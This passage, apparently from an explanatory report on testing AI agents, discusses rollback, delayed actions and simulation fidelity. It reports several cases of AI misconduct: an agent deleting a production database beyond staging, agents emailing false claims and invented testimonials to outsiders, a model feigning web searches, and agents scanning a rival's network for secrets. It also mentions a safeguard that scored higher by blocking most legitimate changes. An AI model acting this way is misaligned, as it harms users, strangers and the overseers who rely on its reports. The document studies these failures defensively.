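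The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the provider, Railway, confirms the technical facts. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the key had access to the whole account. Railway offered narrower keys, but its website didn't make the choice obvious. Deletions through the website took effect after 48 hours, while the older interface that the agent used carried them out immediately.

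Reports of how much data PocketOS lost differ partly because they describe different days.

| Date | What PocketOS was using |
|---|---|
| Friday, April 24 | No production database after the deletion |
| Saturday, April 25 | A backup from three months earlier |
| Sunday, April 26 | Data that Railway had recovered from its own backups |

Techzine reports that the company could not fully recover data from the past few months. That was the situation on Saturday, but both companies later said the data had been recovered. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway both confirmed the recovery, which took about 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive stepped in. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data" back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their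 data* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. The evidence for a full recovery therefore consists of the two companies' statements. The confirmation is more believable because Crane had publicly attacked Railway the day before and had good reason to complain if months of reservations were still missing.

The recovery shows why premise 2 depends on who is trying to restore the data. On Saturday, the deletion looked permanent to Crane, who had no access to a recent copy. Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site, but the deletion had made backups look unavailable on its website. The data was recoverable throughout, but Railway could not tell Crane this for more than a day.

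Such a rescue may not be available next time. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer who had accidentally deleted data with a command inside a database asked for the same help. Someone replied that this was a very different scenario, because in the PocketOS case the agent had deleted the whole volume through Railway's own interface. A tester who plans to rely on a provider's backups should find out in advance which kinds of deletion they cover.

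Even a complete recovery did not undo the disruption that weekend. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. If the firms entered new bookings in the older copy before Sunday, somebody would also have had to merge them with the recovered data.

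Saturday's database also had the kind of inconsistency that Elnozahy and colleagues warn about. PocketOS's data had gone back three months, so customers who had signed up since then no longer had accounts in the restored database, but Stripe was still billing them. Someone who looked only at the database would not have noticed the mismatch.

PocketOS had a separate testing environment but left a key to production within the agent's reach. Crane later accepted responsibility for keeping that key on the company's computer, according to PC Gamer's *Here we go again AI deletes entire company database and all backups*. An agent can use any credentials it finds in a sandbox to act on systems outside it. Before a trial, a tester can search the sandbox for keys, including those unrelated to the task, and check what each one allows.

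### Experiments that reached outsiders

Whereas nobody intended the PocketOS agent to affect anything outside staging, the AI Village deliberately gives its agents access to the outside world. In this public experiment, the nonprofit Sage gives each agent a computer, internet access and access to a shared chat, then sets goals such as raising money for charity. The experiment began in April 2025 with four agents running two hours a day and grew to 27 running eight hours a day, according to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

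Over two weeks in 2025, four Claude models in the Village tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, the project's own account, reports that most of the emails contained false claims. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. The invented addresses limited the damage more than any precaution the operators took.

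One false claim concerned the charity Heifer International. The agents had built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and asked charities to use it. Two Heifer representatives separately declined. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had turned the tool down but had also "validated" it. Over dozens of emails, the claim grew until Claude Opus 4.1 was writing that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. Opus had received one of the two refusals itself, and its notes contained both the refusal and the false claim.

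The operators could have deleted those notes and restarted every agent, but the delivered emails would still have been in the charities' inboxes. A correction could have reached the same people, but might not have reached anyone they had forwarded the claim to.

On December 25, 2025, the agents' goal was to perform random acts of kindness. Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language. Willison (2025) reconstructed the steps from the Village's public logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*.

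| Time (UTC) | What the agent reported | Could the operators still have erased it? |
|---|---|---|
| 18:37 | Entered Pike's address in a new email | Yes |
| 18:39 | Added the subject line | Yes |
| 18:42 | Typed the full message | Yes |
| 18:43 | Sent the email | No |

Before the agent sent the email, deleting the draft would have left Pike unaffected. Pike was furious and said so publicly, and many people discussed the incident online. The Village's co-creator, Adam Binksmith, then announced that the operators had told the agents not to send unsolicited emails.

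Willison argues that a person should decide whether to take up a stranger's time, and objects that nobody reviewed these emails before they went out. Binksmith replies that the project tests how well agents perform real tasks, such as running a shop or organizing an event, and that these tasks require contacting people. Both can be right, because an agent that organizes an event has to write to venues, but the operators could have reviewed each first message to a stranger. Such a review would have made the agents less independent, and so changed what the experiment measured.

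Instructing an agent not to do something is also less reliable than preventing it. Willison first thought the operators should disable the agents' email accounts, but then pointed out that an agent with open internet access could register a new one elsewhere. To contain email reliably, the operators would have to limit the agents' network access, which would also end much of the experiment.

Railway was involved in another case in November 2026. Waqas (2026), in *Railway Engineer Admits Running AI Agents Against Rival Cloud Platform*, reports that a Railway engineer had tested AI agents on Primcloud, a competitor. Primcloud's founder alleged that the agents had looked for customers' secrets and scanned its network. Primcloud lost no data. According to the Russian business magazine Inc., the engineer denied any malicious intent and stopped the program within 15 minutes. Railway's chief executive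 apologized and banned tests on outside organizations without human control.

The unauthorized test did not change the data on Primcloud's servers. But under Primcloud's rules, any scan is a security violation, whatever its purpose, and the staff had to handle this one as a possible attack. The test also led to a public accusation and a new rule at Railway, and stopping the program could not undo either.

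### Putting the recipient inside the sandbox

A tester can avoid affecting strangers by adding a simulated recipient to the sandbox. The agent's email to Pike would go to a private mail server, where a language model playing Pike would read it and might reply. After the trial, the tester would delete the model's context, leaving no memory of the email. Premise 3 would then be false, because the email would have reached nobody outside the tester's control.

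A private mail server would have recorded everything the agent did before it got a reply, including whom it chose to write to and what it wrote, so testers could have checked whether its claims were true. That is enough for many tests. For example, an agent that sends a customer's address to the wrong person has failed, however the recipient reacts.

The Village's agents emailed games journalists to promote a puzzle game and invented users and testimonials for it. No misunderstood reply had prompted these false claims, so a test with a mail server that delivered nothing could have exposed the agents' tendency to make them. The same test would not have produced the Heifer story, which began with a real charity's refusal.

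The tester loses evidence about the recipient. A simulated person's reactions depend on its model and instructions, so the test can't show that the tester's expectations about people are wrong. Binksmith said that the reaction to the Village's emails was more negative than the team would have predicted. If the team had written the instructions for a simulated Pike, it might have sent a polite thank-you, and the trial would have counted as a successful act of kindness. Zhou and colleagues found a similar bias in customer service tests, where most general-purpose models were more polite than real people.

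A larger sandbox also has to leave some people out. Pike told other people about the email, and their response led the operators to change the agents' instructions. To reproduce this, a tester would also have to simulate Pike's readers and the people they told. Each added group requires another guess about how people behave. If the tester simulates only Pike, the simulation leaves out the public reaction, which did more than the email itself to end the practice.

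A tester can't return a person to the moment before they read an email, but can send each trial's email to a different volunteer. Because the recipients differ, the trials are comparable only on average, and volunteers who expect strange emails may be more patient than Pike was. Observing rare reactions also requires many volunteers, just as observing rare failures requires many trials.

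## Undoing or delaying actions on external systems

An email test can use a simulated recipient inside the sandbox, but some tests need a real service that the tester can't copy or restore. The tester can let the agent's actions happen and cancel them afterwards, which is called compensation. This gives the agent real replies but leaves traces on the service. The tester can instead hold the actions back until the task is over, which leaves no traces but means the agent has to continue without the service's replies.

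### Sagas

Database engineers worked out rules for compensation, which means cancelling the effects of completed actions, long before anyone had to undo an AI agent's actions. A database transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. While one runs, the database often locks the rows involved, so a transaction that lasts for hours keeps other users waiting. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such a job into a saga, a series of short transactions that take effect one at a time. For each step, the programmer also writes a compensating transaction that cancels it. If step 4 fails, the system cancels steps 3, 2 and 1, in that order.

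An order at the shop could be a saga with three steps: set aside the last lamp in stock, charge the customer's card, and book a courier. If no courier is available, the shop refunds the card and puts the lamp back on sale. The customer still has a charge and a refund on the card statement, and somebody else may have found the lamp sold out and bought one elsewhere. Each step of a saga takes effect immediately, so other people can see its results before they are undone.

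The programmer of a saga knows the steps in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the software around it has to work out how to cancel each action during the run. Few systems do this, and Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed offered any kind of rollback.

### How Planarian undoes database changes

Planarian, the system by Guo and colleagues that restores local files from snapshots and repairs remote databases by compensation, prepares each undo before the change happens. The agent's database requests pass through a program called the state proxy, which sits between the harness and the database's MCP server. For each request, the proxy does the following:

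1. It checks whether it can make the request reversible, and rejects the request if it can't.
2. It copies the rows that the request will change.
3. It runs the request.
4. It records which rows the request affected, including any new ones.
5. It adds a compensating action to an undo log.

Steps 2 to 4 run as one database transaction, so the database never makes the change without saving the old rows. The prototype handles only SQL requests. Another kind of service, such as a calendar, would need its own rules for saving and restoring data.

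In the shop task, customer 101 owes $80 at the start. An agent makes four changes:

| Request | What the proxy saves | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct the amount owed to $70 | Customer 101's row, with $80 | Write back $80 |
| 2. Take off another $5 as an apology | Customer 101's row, with $70 | Write back $70 |
| 3. Add a note about the complaint | The new note's number, 9 | Delete note 9 |
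| 4. Delete a duplicate customer record | The whole row for customer 102 | Put the row back |

A snapshot stores the current position in the list of requests. To return to the starting point, Planarian stops the sandbox, runs the compensating actions from newest to oldest, and then restores the local files and programs. The customer's balance goes from $65 to $70 and then to $80. In the opposite order, Planarian would write $80 and then $70, leaving the customer with the wrong balance.

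Even a correct rollback may leave small differences. Many databases number new rows with a counter that doesn't go backwards, so the next agent's note could be number 10.

Guo and colleagues replayed recorded requests from 50 database tasks, taking a snapshot after each request. With Planarian, each database request took 1.3 times as long, but the total time rose by only 3% because most of it was spent waiting for the language model. The test did not measure how often an undo fails.

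Planarian also leaves the model's context unchanged, which helps the agent retry because the context still shows which attempts failed. A tester who needs independent trials has to clear the context as well, or the second agent's context will include what the first one did.

### The later-writer problem

Planarian's guarantee depends on no other user of the service affecting the data that the agent can read or change. Suppose a colleague at the shop records a $20 purchase by customer 101 after the agent's four changes, which raises the amount from $65 to $85. The rollback then writes back $70 and then $80, which erases the purchase and leaves the amount at $80 instead of $100.

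The problem can also arise between agents, as in the Cursor reports that Zheng and colleagues collected. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) suggests detecting conflicts before one agent's rollback affects another's work, but does not specify how.

The same assumption limits forking. If a tester forks the sandbox before the agent corrects the record, each copy has its own files, but both use the same database. A correction in one copy also appears in the other, and a rollback in one could overwrite a change from the other. Planarian therefore doesn't let a forked sandbox use a service that offers only compensation.

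Some databases, such as Neon and Dolt, can create branches, which would give each fork a separate version of the data. Without branching, the tester has to run the attempts one at a time and roll back between them. This makes the staged estimates of rare failures described earlier much slower, because they may need a hundred copies from a single point.

### Canceling an action that may not have happened

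*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where agents' errors arise, notes that Planarian works only if a compensating action exists and succeeds. The tester also has to know whether the original action took place. If the connection fails, the harness may get no reply even though the service carried out the request.

Suppose the agent asks a payment company to refund a customer $10 and never receives a reply. The tester's cleanup script assumes the refund went through and charges the customer $10 to reverse it. If the payment company never received the request, the customer loses $10. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) calls this an orphaned compensation. The script can avoid it by first checking the refund's status with the payment company. If the company offers no way to check, reversing the refund, repeating the request and doing nothing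 all carry a risk.

In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when an agent repeats a request that was never confirmed. They ran small open-weight models on 12 business tasks, such as renewing a subscription, both normally and with the confirmation dropped after the service had made the change. The agents completed 84% of the normal trials, but when they repeated unconfirmed requests, 53% of the trials with a dropped confirmation ended with a duplicate effect.

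Attaching a unique reference to each request lowered the share of trials with duplicates only to 45%, because just three of the 12 services checked the references. Those three produced no duplicates. Logging requests on the agent's side, with no way to query the service, still left duplicates in 52% of trials. An undo log has the same weakness, since it can record what the agent requested but not what a service did if it didn't respond.

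MCP lets a service attach four yes-or-no labels to a tool: whether it only reads, whether it is destructive, whether repeating it is safe, and whether it affects outside systems. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on public MCP servers and found that 26% had no labels. Even a full set of labels doesn't include which tool would cancel the action or how to check whether the action happened, so testers still have to find this out for each tool separately.

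### How Cordon delays external actions

Delaying actions avoids these uncertainties because there is nothing to cancel. Crash-recovery systems already delay output until they can recover the state that produced it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) delays output for longer, until software has checked the whole task.

Their main example is an agent that investigates an outage. It reads logs that happen to contain a secret access key, summarizes them, writes a note and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on duty. Reading logs and sending a message are both normal, so a check of each call separately would allow them. The violation appears only when the summary carries the key into the message. Cordon handles such a task in four steps:

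1. It applies file changes to a private copy of the workspace. The agent's later reads use this copy, so its own edits appear to be in place.
2. It puts messages and other external actions in an outbox. Each entry lists the recipient, the contents and the earlier results that the contents came from.
3. When the task ends, it checks the file changes and the outbox together against the user's instructions, the agent's permissions and the organization's rules.
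4. If everything passes, it moves the file changes into the real workspace and sends the messages. Otherwise it discards both.

If Cordon crashes while sending an action, it resends the action only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks that each contained a violation. An unprotected agent completed the violation in all 45. Versions of existing defenses stopped 14 of them in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built these tasks around violations that develop over several steps, the kind Cordon is designed to find, so the result doesn't predict how well it would stop other kinds. On ordinary tasks from two benchmarks, agents scored about the same with Cordon as without it.

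A tester can leave the held actions unreleased, as with the withheld email described earlier, then grade and delete them. This works only for actions that pass through Cordon. If a plugin contacts a service by another route, its message goes out immediately.

### When the agent needs the real reply

An agent expects a reply to every tool call, so a system that delays an action has to supply one. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines delay with compensation so that most replies are real. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a rental car, and then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the reservations at once because it can cancel them later, and the agent receives the companies' real confirmations. Atomix holds the email and returns a reply saying that the message is queued.

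Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that should never have gone out, for example because a later step failed. Compensation alone let 400 through, and Atomix let through none. Both systems delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. When the researchers gave the email tool the wrong label, Atomix didn't hold its messages, and 300 of the unwanted emails went out. The protection therefore depends on somebody labeling every tool correctly.

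A "queued" reply is enough for an email at the end of a task, but it is less useful when the agent needs information from the service.

| What the agent needs | Can the system hold the action? | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation that the request was accepted | Yes, with a "queued" reply | Sending the apology |
| A value to copy into a later request | Yes, with a placeholder | Putting the refund number in the email |
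| A fact that determines the next step | Only if the service can provide it without the action | The courier's price for a replacement |
| Another person's decision | No | The customer's answer to an offer of store credit |

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a placeholder format that lets one tool call refer to the result of an earlier call before that result exists. A system like Cordon could use this format to write the email with a blank for the refund number, then fill in the number when it releases the refund. But the model can't base a decision on a blank. If the refund fails on release because the customer has closed the card account, the agent has already finished, so it misses the chance to ask the customer for other payment details.

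Trofimov and Novikov give an example in which an agent doesn't know the prices before it books. With a travel budget of €1,500, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent can cancel the hotel but not the flight. Delaying the bookings would help only if the agent could find out the prices first. Some companies give a quote without taking a booking, and some reserve a seat for a limited time. A temporary reservation is a small side effect, because nobody else can book the seat until it expires.

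Neither undoing nor delaying actions works for testing negotiation. A shop's agent has to make an offer to learn whether a customer who wants $30 in cash would accept $15 in store credit, so the tester needs a real or simulated customer.

Delay can also change the behavior that the tester wants to measure. A careful agent might look for its apology in the sent folder, find nothing and send it again. A grader might then penalize the agent for a duplicate that the delay caused. The tester can prevent this by showing held messages in the sent folder, as Cordon shows an agent its own file changes.

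Outside a test, somebody eventually has to release the held actions, and there is no guarantee that several irreversible ones will all succeed or all fail together. If an agent buys two nonrefundable tickets, the first purchase may succeed and the second fail. Only the sellers could prevent this, by agreeing to prepare both sales before completing either, so Mohammadi and colleagues record such cases for a person to resolve. A tester can avoid the problem by deleting the outbox, but the test then doesn't show what happens when only some of the actions succeed.

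### Exact restoration and five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi distinguish restoring a database row from canceling a hotel booking, although both are commonly called "undoing". They use the three conditions for exact restoration introduced earlier: a full record of the earlier state, the power to write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. If any condition fails, the best available result is compensation. By this standard, Planarian can restore the contents of a database that only the tester uses, but the same rollback is compensation if customers can see the database.

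*Can You Undo It?*, a study dated November 17, 2026, turns this distinction into five classes and applies them to 536 tools on 20 MCP servers.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing | Reading the customer's record | 333 |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Editing a private file after saving a copy | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further action brings things to an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost | Booking a courier with a fixed cancellation fee | 18 |
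| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing a colleague's access to the database | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Emailing a customer | 115 |

An action with several effects belongs to the least reversible class that applies, and an unrecognized action counts as R4. The suggested policy lets an agent perform R0 and R1 actions without asking. It requires approval or an agreed budget for R2, approval every time for R3, and explicit authorization for R4.

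Of the 203 tools that can change something, 115 (57%) are in R4 and only 31 (15%) are in R1. These figures come from draft labels that Waghmare and Sufi produced with AI assistance, and the 20 servers are not a random sample. A tool's class also depends on where it runs. An email tool that belongs in R4 at a real shop could be fully resettable on a private mail server.

The reversibility labels were hard to agree on. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them, matching the draft label for only 75. Sufi rated 67 tools less reversible than the draft did and six more reversible. The review was not independent, since Sufi is one of the two authors and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools.

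Most of the disagreement was in the middle of the scale. The review kept 28 of the 34 sampled R0 tools in R0 and 30 of the 34 sampled R4 tools in R4, but only one of the 31 R1 tools in R1. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, so difficult cases were overrepresented. If the match rate within each class held for all 536 tools, about 74% of the labels would match.

One cause of disagreement was whether to count incidental notifications. If an edit to a shared document also sends an alert to an outside partner, a tester can restore the document, but the partner has already seen the alert. The study classifies such an edit by whether the document can be restored, but a stricter reviewer would put it in R4.

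Waghmare and Sufi also translated MCP's yes-or-no labels into their classes. The result differed from the draft class for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. No combination of MCP labels can express R2, the class for compensable tools, so the translation could not classify any compensable tool correctly.

Approval rules based on the classes were tested on 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 runs, a successful attack could be linked to a particular action. The class-based rules would have paused all 29 of these actions, compared with 18 for a simple rule that requires approval before every change. All 11 additional catches depended on treating visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data. In 1,209 harmless runs, the class-based rules would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simple rule. The recordings can't show what the agent would have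 done after a refusal.

### Undo commands that erased later work

The study's experiments show that an undo can restore the starting state and still do damage. The file tests compared the whole-copy restore described earlier with two more careful methods, running each on four versions of a document.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole saved copy | Restore only if the file is unchanged | Merge the changes |
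|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Exact restoration | Exact restoration | Exact restoration |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Erased that person's work | Left the file alone | Removed the agent's edit and kept the other |
| Someone edited the same line | Erased that person's work | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |

All four versions gave the same result in every case. Leaving the file alone protects the other person's work, but the agent's mistake remains until someone resolves the conflict.

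In one test with Git, the agent saved a version of the project, called a commit, and then a colleague saved another. The usual undo command, which goes back by one commit, removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file was still on disk. In another test, the agent made its commit while Git was merging two lines of work. The undo restored the files but not the markers that show a merge is in progress. Waghmare and Sufi had labeled this tool R1, but these failures show that the label holds only under certain conditions.

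They found similar problems in SQLite, a small database program:

- An agent created a table and the undo deleted it. If the table used automatic numbering, an empty internal table for the counter remained.
- An agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it. Deleting the table erased the colleague's row, but left the database looking exactly as it had before the agent started.
- An agent changed a value, and the database saved the change before replying. SQLite's own rollback command then had nothing to undo.

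A common way to test an undo is to compare the database afterwards with its starting state. A tester who did this would miss the lost row and report success, because the row was added after the starting state was recorded. The comparison is still the right one for resetting a private sandbox. For an undo feature that people will use on live data, the tester should have someone else change the data during the trial and check that the change survives.

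A conditional undo solved the problem for single values by restoring the saved value only if the row still contained what the agent had put there. In the shop's database, it would change $70 back to $80 only if the record still contained $70. The undo worked when another user had changed a different row, and kept that user's change, but it did nothing when another user had changed the same row.

The classes can also depend on details that aren't clear from a tool's name. When an agent closed a browser tab with an unsaved draft in a plain text box, reopening the tab restored the draft in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Drafts in a richer text editor were lost in all three browsers.

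Each Git and SQLite scenario used only two versions of the data, and Waghmare and Sufi chose the scenarios to probe particular claims. The experiments therefore show that these failures can happen, but not how often. In every scenario, the other user also finished before the undo began. In real use, someone could change a row between the check and the restore, unless the database performs both as one step.

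### POLAR's score for reversibility

Before an agent changes anything, *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) looks for a sequence of tool calls that would undo the change. It gives each step a score from 0 to 1 instead of a class. It relies on rules that a person has written for each tool. In the table, *w* is that person's confidence in the rule, with a maximum of 1.

| Tier | Kind of action | Score |
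|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool reverses it exactly | *w* |
| T2 | It is reversible while a stated condition holds | *w* if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| T3 | Another tool compensates for it with some loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| T4 | It uses something up permanently | 0 |
| T5 | It affects something outside the system | 0 |

POLAR takes the lowest score in the sequence as the overall score and blocks the action if it is below 0.80. Suppose an agent updates a record, which scores 1, and books a courier with a cancellation fee. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, the booking scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855. This is also the overall score, so POLAR allows both actions. Adding an email to the customer would lower the overall score to 0, so POLAR would block the plan.

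Taking the minimum keeps many easily undone steps from hiding an irreversible one, but it ignores costs that add up. Ten courier bookings would still score 0.855, although canceling them would incur ten fees. Waghmare and Sufi's R2 class handles this better because it allows a budget for the total cost.

POLAR has the advantage of checking the current state of the database, so the same tool can count as reversible in one situation and not in another. However, it never runs the undo sequence or tests whether the sequence would work. A rule that Git's undo command reverses a commit would receive a high score even during a merge, unless whoever wrote the rule had considered merges.

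Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, four of the six models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two strongest models scored lower with POLAR than without it.

Blocking almost everything may explain much of the gain. In a further airline test with one small model, Kang and colleagues removed all but the T1 rules. The airline had none, so POLAR refused nearly every change. The score still rose by 0.087, versus 0.080 with the full rules. A weak agent can evidently score higher by leaving the database alone than by making a wrong change.

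On the shop tasks, gpt-oss-120B's average score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR most often blocked this model's calls to return or exchange delivered goods. Many of these calls may have been what the customer had asked for, but the researchers did not record which of the blocked calls would have been mistakes.

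## Whether a result in the sandbox holds in the real system

Suppose the shop's tester resets everything correctly and runs 300 independent trials, and the agent refunds the right customer every time. The rule of three then puts the agent's failure rate in the sandbox below about 1%. To conclude that the agent will do as well with real customers, the tester needs four more premises:

1. The tested situations resemble the ones the agent will meet at work.
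2. The sandbox responds to the agent's actions as the real system would.
3. The agent acts the same way when it may suspect a test.
4. The outcome that the tester measures is the one that matters to the shop.

Running more trials in the sandbox doesn't provide evidence that a result will hold in the real system. If the mock payment service accepts refunds that the real one would refuse, it will keep accepting them however many trials are run.

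### Four places where a sandbox can differ

Robots trained in simulation often do worse in the real world, and engineers call the difference the sim-to-real gap. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language-model agents. It defines the gap as an agent's score in simulation minus its score on the same measure in the real environment, and sorts the causes by the parts of a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step decision-making.

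| Part | What it means for an agent | Possible difference in the shop task |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The text and data it reads | Test complaints are in clear English, while real ones contain typos or other languages |
| Action | The tools it can call | The sandbox has one refund tool, while the shop has three with similar names |
| Transition | What happens after a call | The mock answers at once, while the real service may time out or send half a reply |
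| Reward | What counts as success | The grader checks the refund but ignores fees and delays |

Their detailed example is an observation gap. When users wrote in Chinese instead of English, GPT-5's error rate in calling tools rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. A tester with only English complaints would miss this increase. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in values in the user's language where the tool required English.

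A single gap figure can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose an agent passes 90 of 100 scenarios in the sandbox and 90 at the shop, so the gap is zero. If the ten scenarios it fails at the shop all passed in the sandbox, then 11% of its sandbox passes were misleading. The tester can find this only by comparing the two results for each scenario.

### Taking test cases from real use

Testers can only write the cases they think of. Few would have thought to test the agent in Project Vend with a surge of customer requests for tungsten cubes. One remedy is to take test cases from records of real use.

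In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often a new model would misbehave, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from which OpenAI had removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the model's release, the same graders counted these misbehaviours in its real conversations to check the forecasts.

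For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. Where OpenAI also had tests made from deliberately difficult prompts, the forecasts were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model, though they were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

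The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers reran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. They found that the largest errors came mainly from differences between the test setup and the live service. With a perfect setup, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. A test with realistic cases can therefore still give inaccurate results if its environment responds differently from the real one.

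Agents are harder to test this way, because an agent's next step depends on the state of files and services at the time. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 recorded sessions in which OpenAI employees worked with the company's coding agent, Codex. A language model simulated the tools' replies, and a second model was shown a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time at first, but 49.5% of the time, about the level of guessing, when the simulator also had the original session, a copy of the code from that moment, a database of past tool replies, and read-only access to network services. The copy of the code works like a snapshot, since the simulator can run many of the agent's commands in it and return the actual results.

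The method can find only failures that are in the records. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of 1 million, and a shop that has never used an agent has no records to sample.

### SimVerity and the lamps that were still on

A simulator can only imitate behaviour that its builder knew about, so testers can't confirm its accuracy by studying the simulator alone. They have to run the same scenarios in the simulator and the real system. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with SimuHome, a smart-home simulator, and a real home with ordinary smart lamps.

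A camera provided evidence independent of the home's own software. Before each session, the researchers tested whether the camera could distinguish a lit lamp from an unlit one. When dusk or midday sun made this impossible, they discarded the session instead of counting it as agreement. For each kind of success, they calculated the false clearance risk, the probability that a scenario fails in the real home given that it passed in the simulator.

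In the main comparison, a fixed program switched a lamp and checked it after a set delay of 0.05 seconds or more. All 240 trials succeeded in the simulator, but the real results depended on how success was defined.

| Requirement | Real failures among the 240 cleared trials |
|---|---|
| The change is complete when the command returns | 240 |
| The home's software reports the new state at the time of the check | 20 |
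| The camera sees the new state at the time of the check | 42 |
| The lamp ends up in the right state | 0 |

All 42 failures on camera occurred when the program turned a lamp off and checked within a quarter of a second. The lamp was still lit but went out soon afterwards. This delay is harmless for a lamp, but it could matter for a heater if an agent checks too early and then tells the owner that the heater is off. Zhan and colleagues used lamps because rehearsing such mistakes with real heaters would be dangerous.

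The failures also appeared when an agent chose its own tool calls. In 32 trials with a planning agent, the camera recorded 12 failures that the simulator had marked as passes, and again every lamp ended up in the right state.

A second simulator did not help. On 160 of the original trials, it gave the same result as SimuHome in every case that both could check, and it missed the same failures. Both simulators leave out the same delay, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

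### Predicting failures on an unmeasured path

Measuring every scenario in a real home would make the simulator pointless, so Zhan and colleagues tested whether some measurements could predict others. They grouped the results of 586 trials by kind of success, direction of the switch and path (the chain of devices involved). If *k* of *n* cleared trials in a group had failed, they estimated the risk as (*k* + ½)/(*n* + 1), so ten trials without a failure give an estimated risk of 4.5% rather than zero.

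They then froze these estimates and tried a new path, in which a door sensor switched a lamp. Until then, they had run this path only with virtual devices connected to the home's real software. The table gives Brier scores, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of failure and the result (1 for failure, 0 for success). Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

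| Prediction method | First 3 sessions (36 trials) | Next 8 sessions (96 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the simulated pass (1% risk) | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Past failure rate for the path and delay | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| Lookup of each device's past timings | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| SimVerity's risk estimates | 0.111 | 0.088 |

SimVerity's estimates beat the path averages in all eleven sessions, and trusting the simulator was the worst method in both groups. However, the simple lookup beat SimVerity in seven of the last eight sessions, when curtains controlled the lighting. Zhan and colleagues hypothesize that SimVerity may work better when conditions change. The evidence is also limited, because all eleven sessions took place in one home and six of the last eight produced identical results across their twelve trials.

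The audit found no false clearances in 200 trials at two other sites, an office and a second home. The devices tested there report a new state only after confirming it, so the software could not report a change too early. The cameras there could not time events within a second, so the trials couldn't show whether brief failures like the original 42 also occurred.

### From lamps to refunds, websites and trades

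The rate of 42 in 240 applies to those lamps and delays, and Zhan and colleagues did not test business software, websites or payments. The method should still be useful there, because those systems also accept requests before completing them. A mock may mark a refund as finished immediately, while a real refund can fail days after the payment company accepts it.

To measure false clearances, the shop's tester could send a few small refunds to a colleague's card and compare each with the same trial in the sandbox. The tester would check the colleague's bank statement instead of using the camera. For an email, the tester could check the recipient's inbox, and for a website, a second browser logged in as another user. These trials would have real side effects, but only on people who had agreed to them.

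Comparing simulated trials with real ones is less suitable for trading, because small real orders can reveal delays and fees that a simulator leaves out, but not the market impact of a large order. Rare failures are also hard to study this way, since each comparison needs a real trial as well as a simulated one.

### Choosing the outcome

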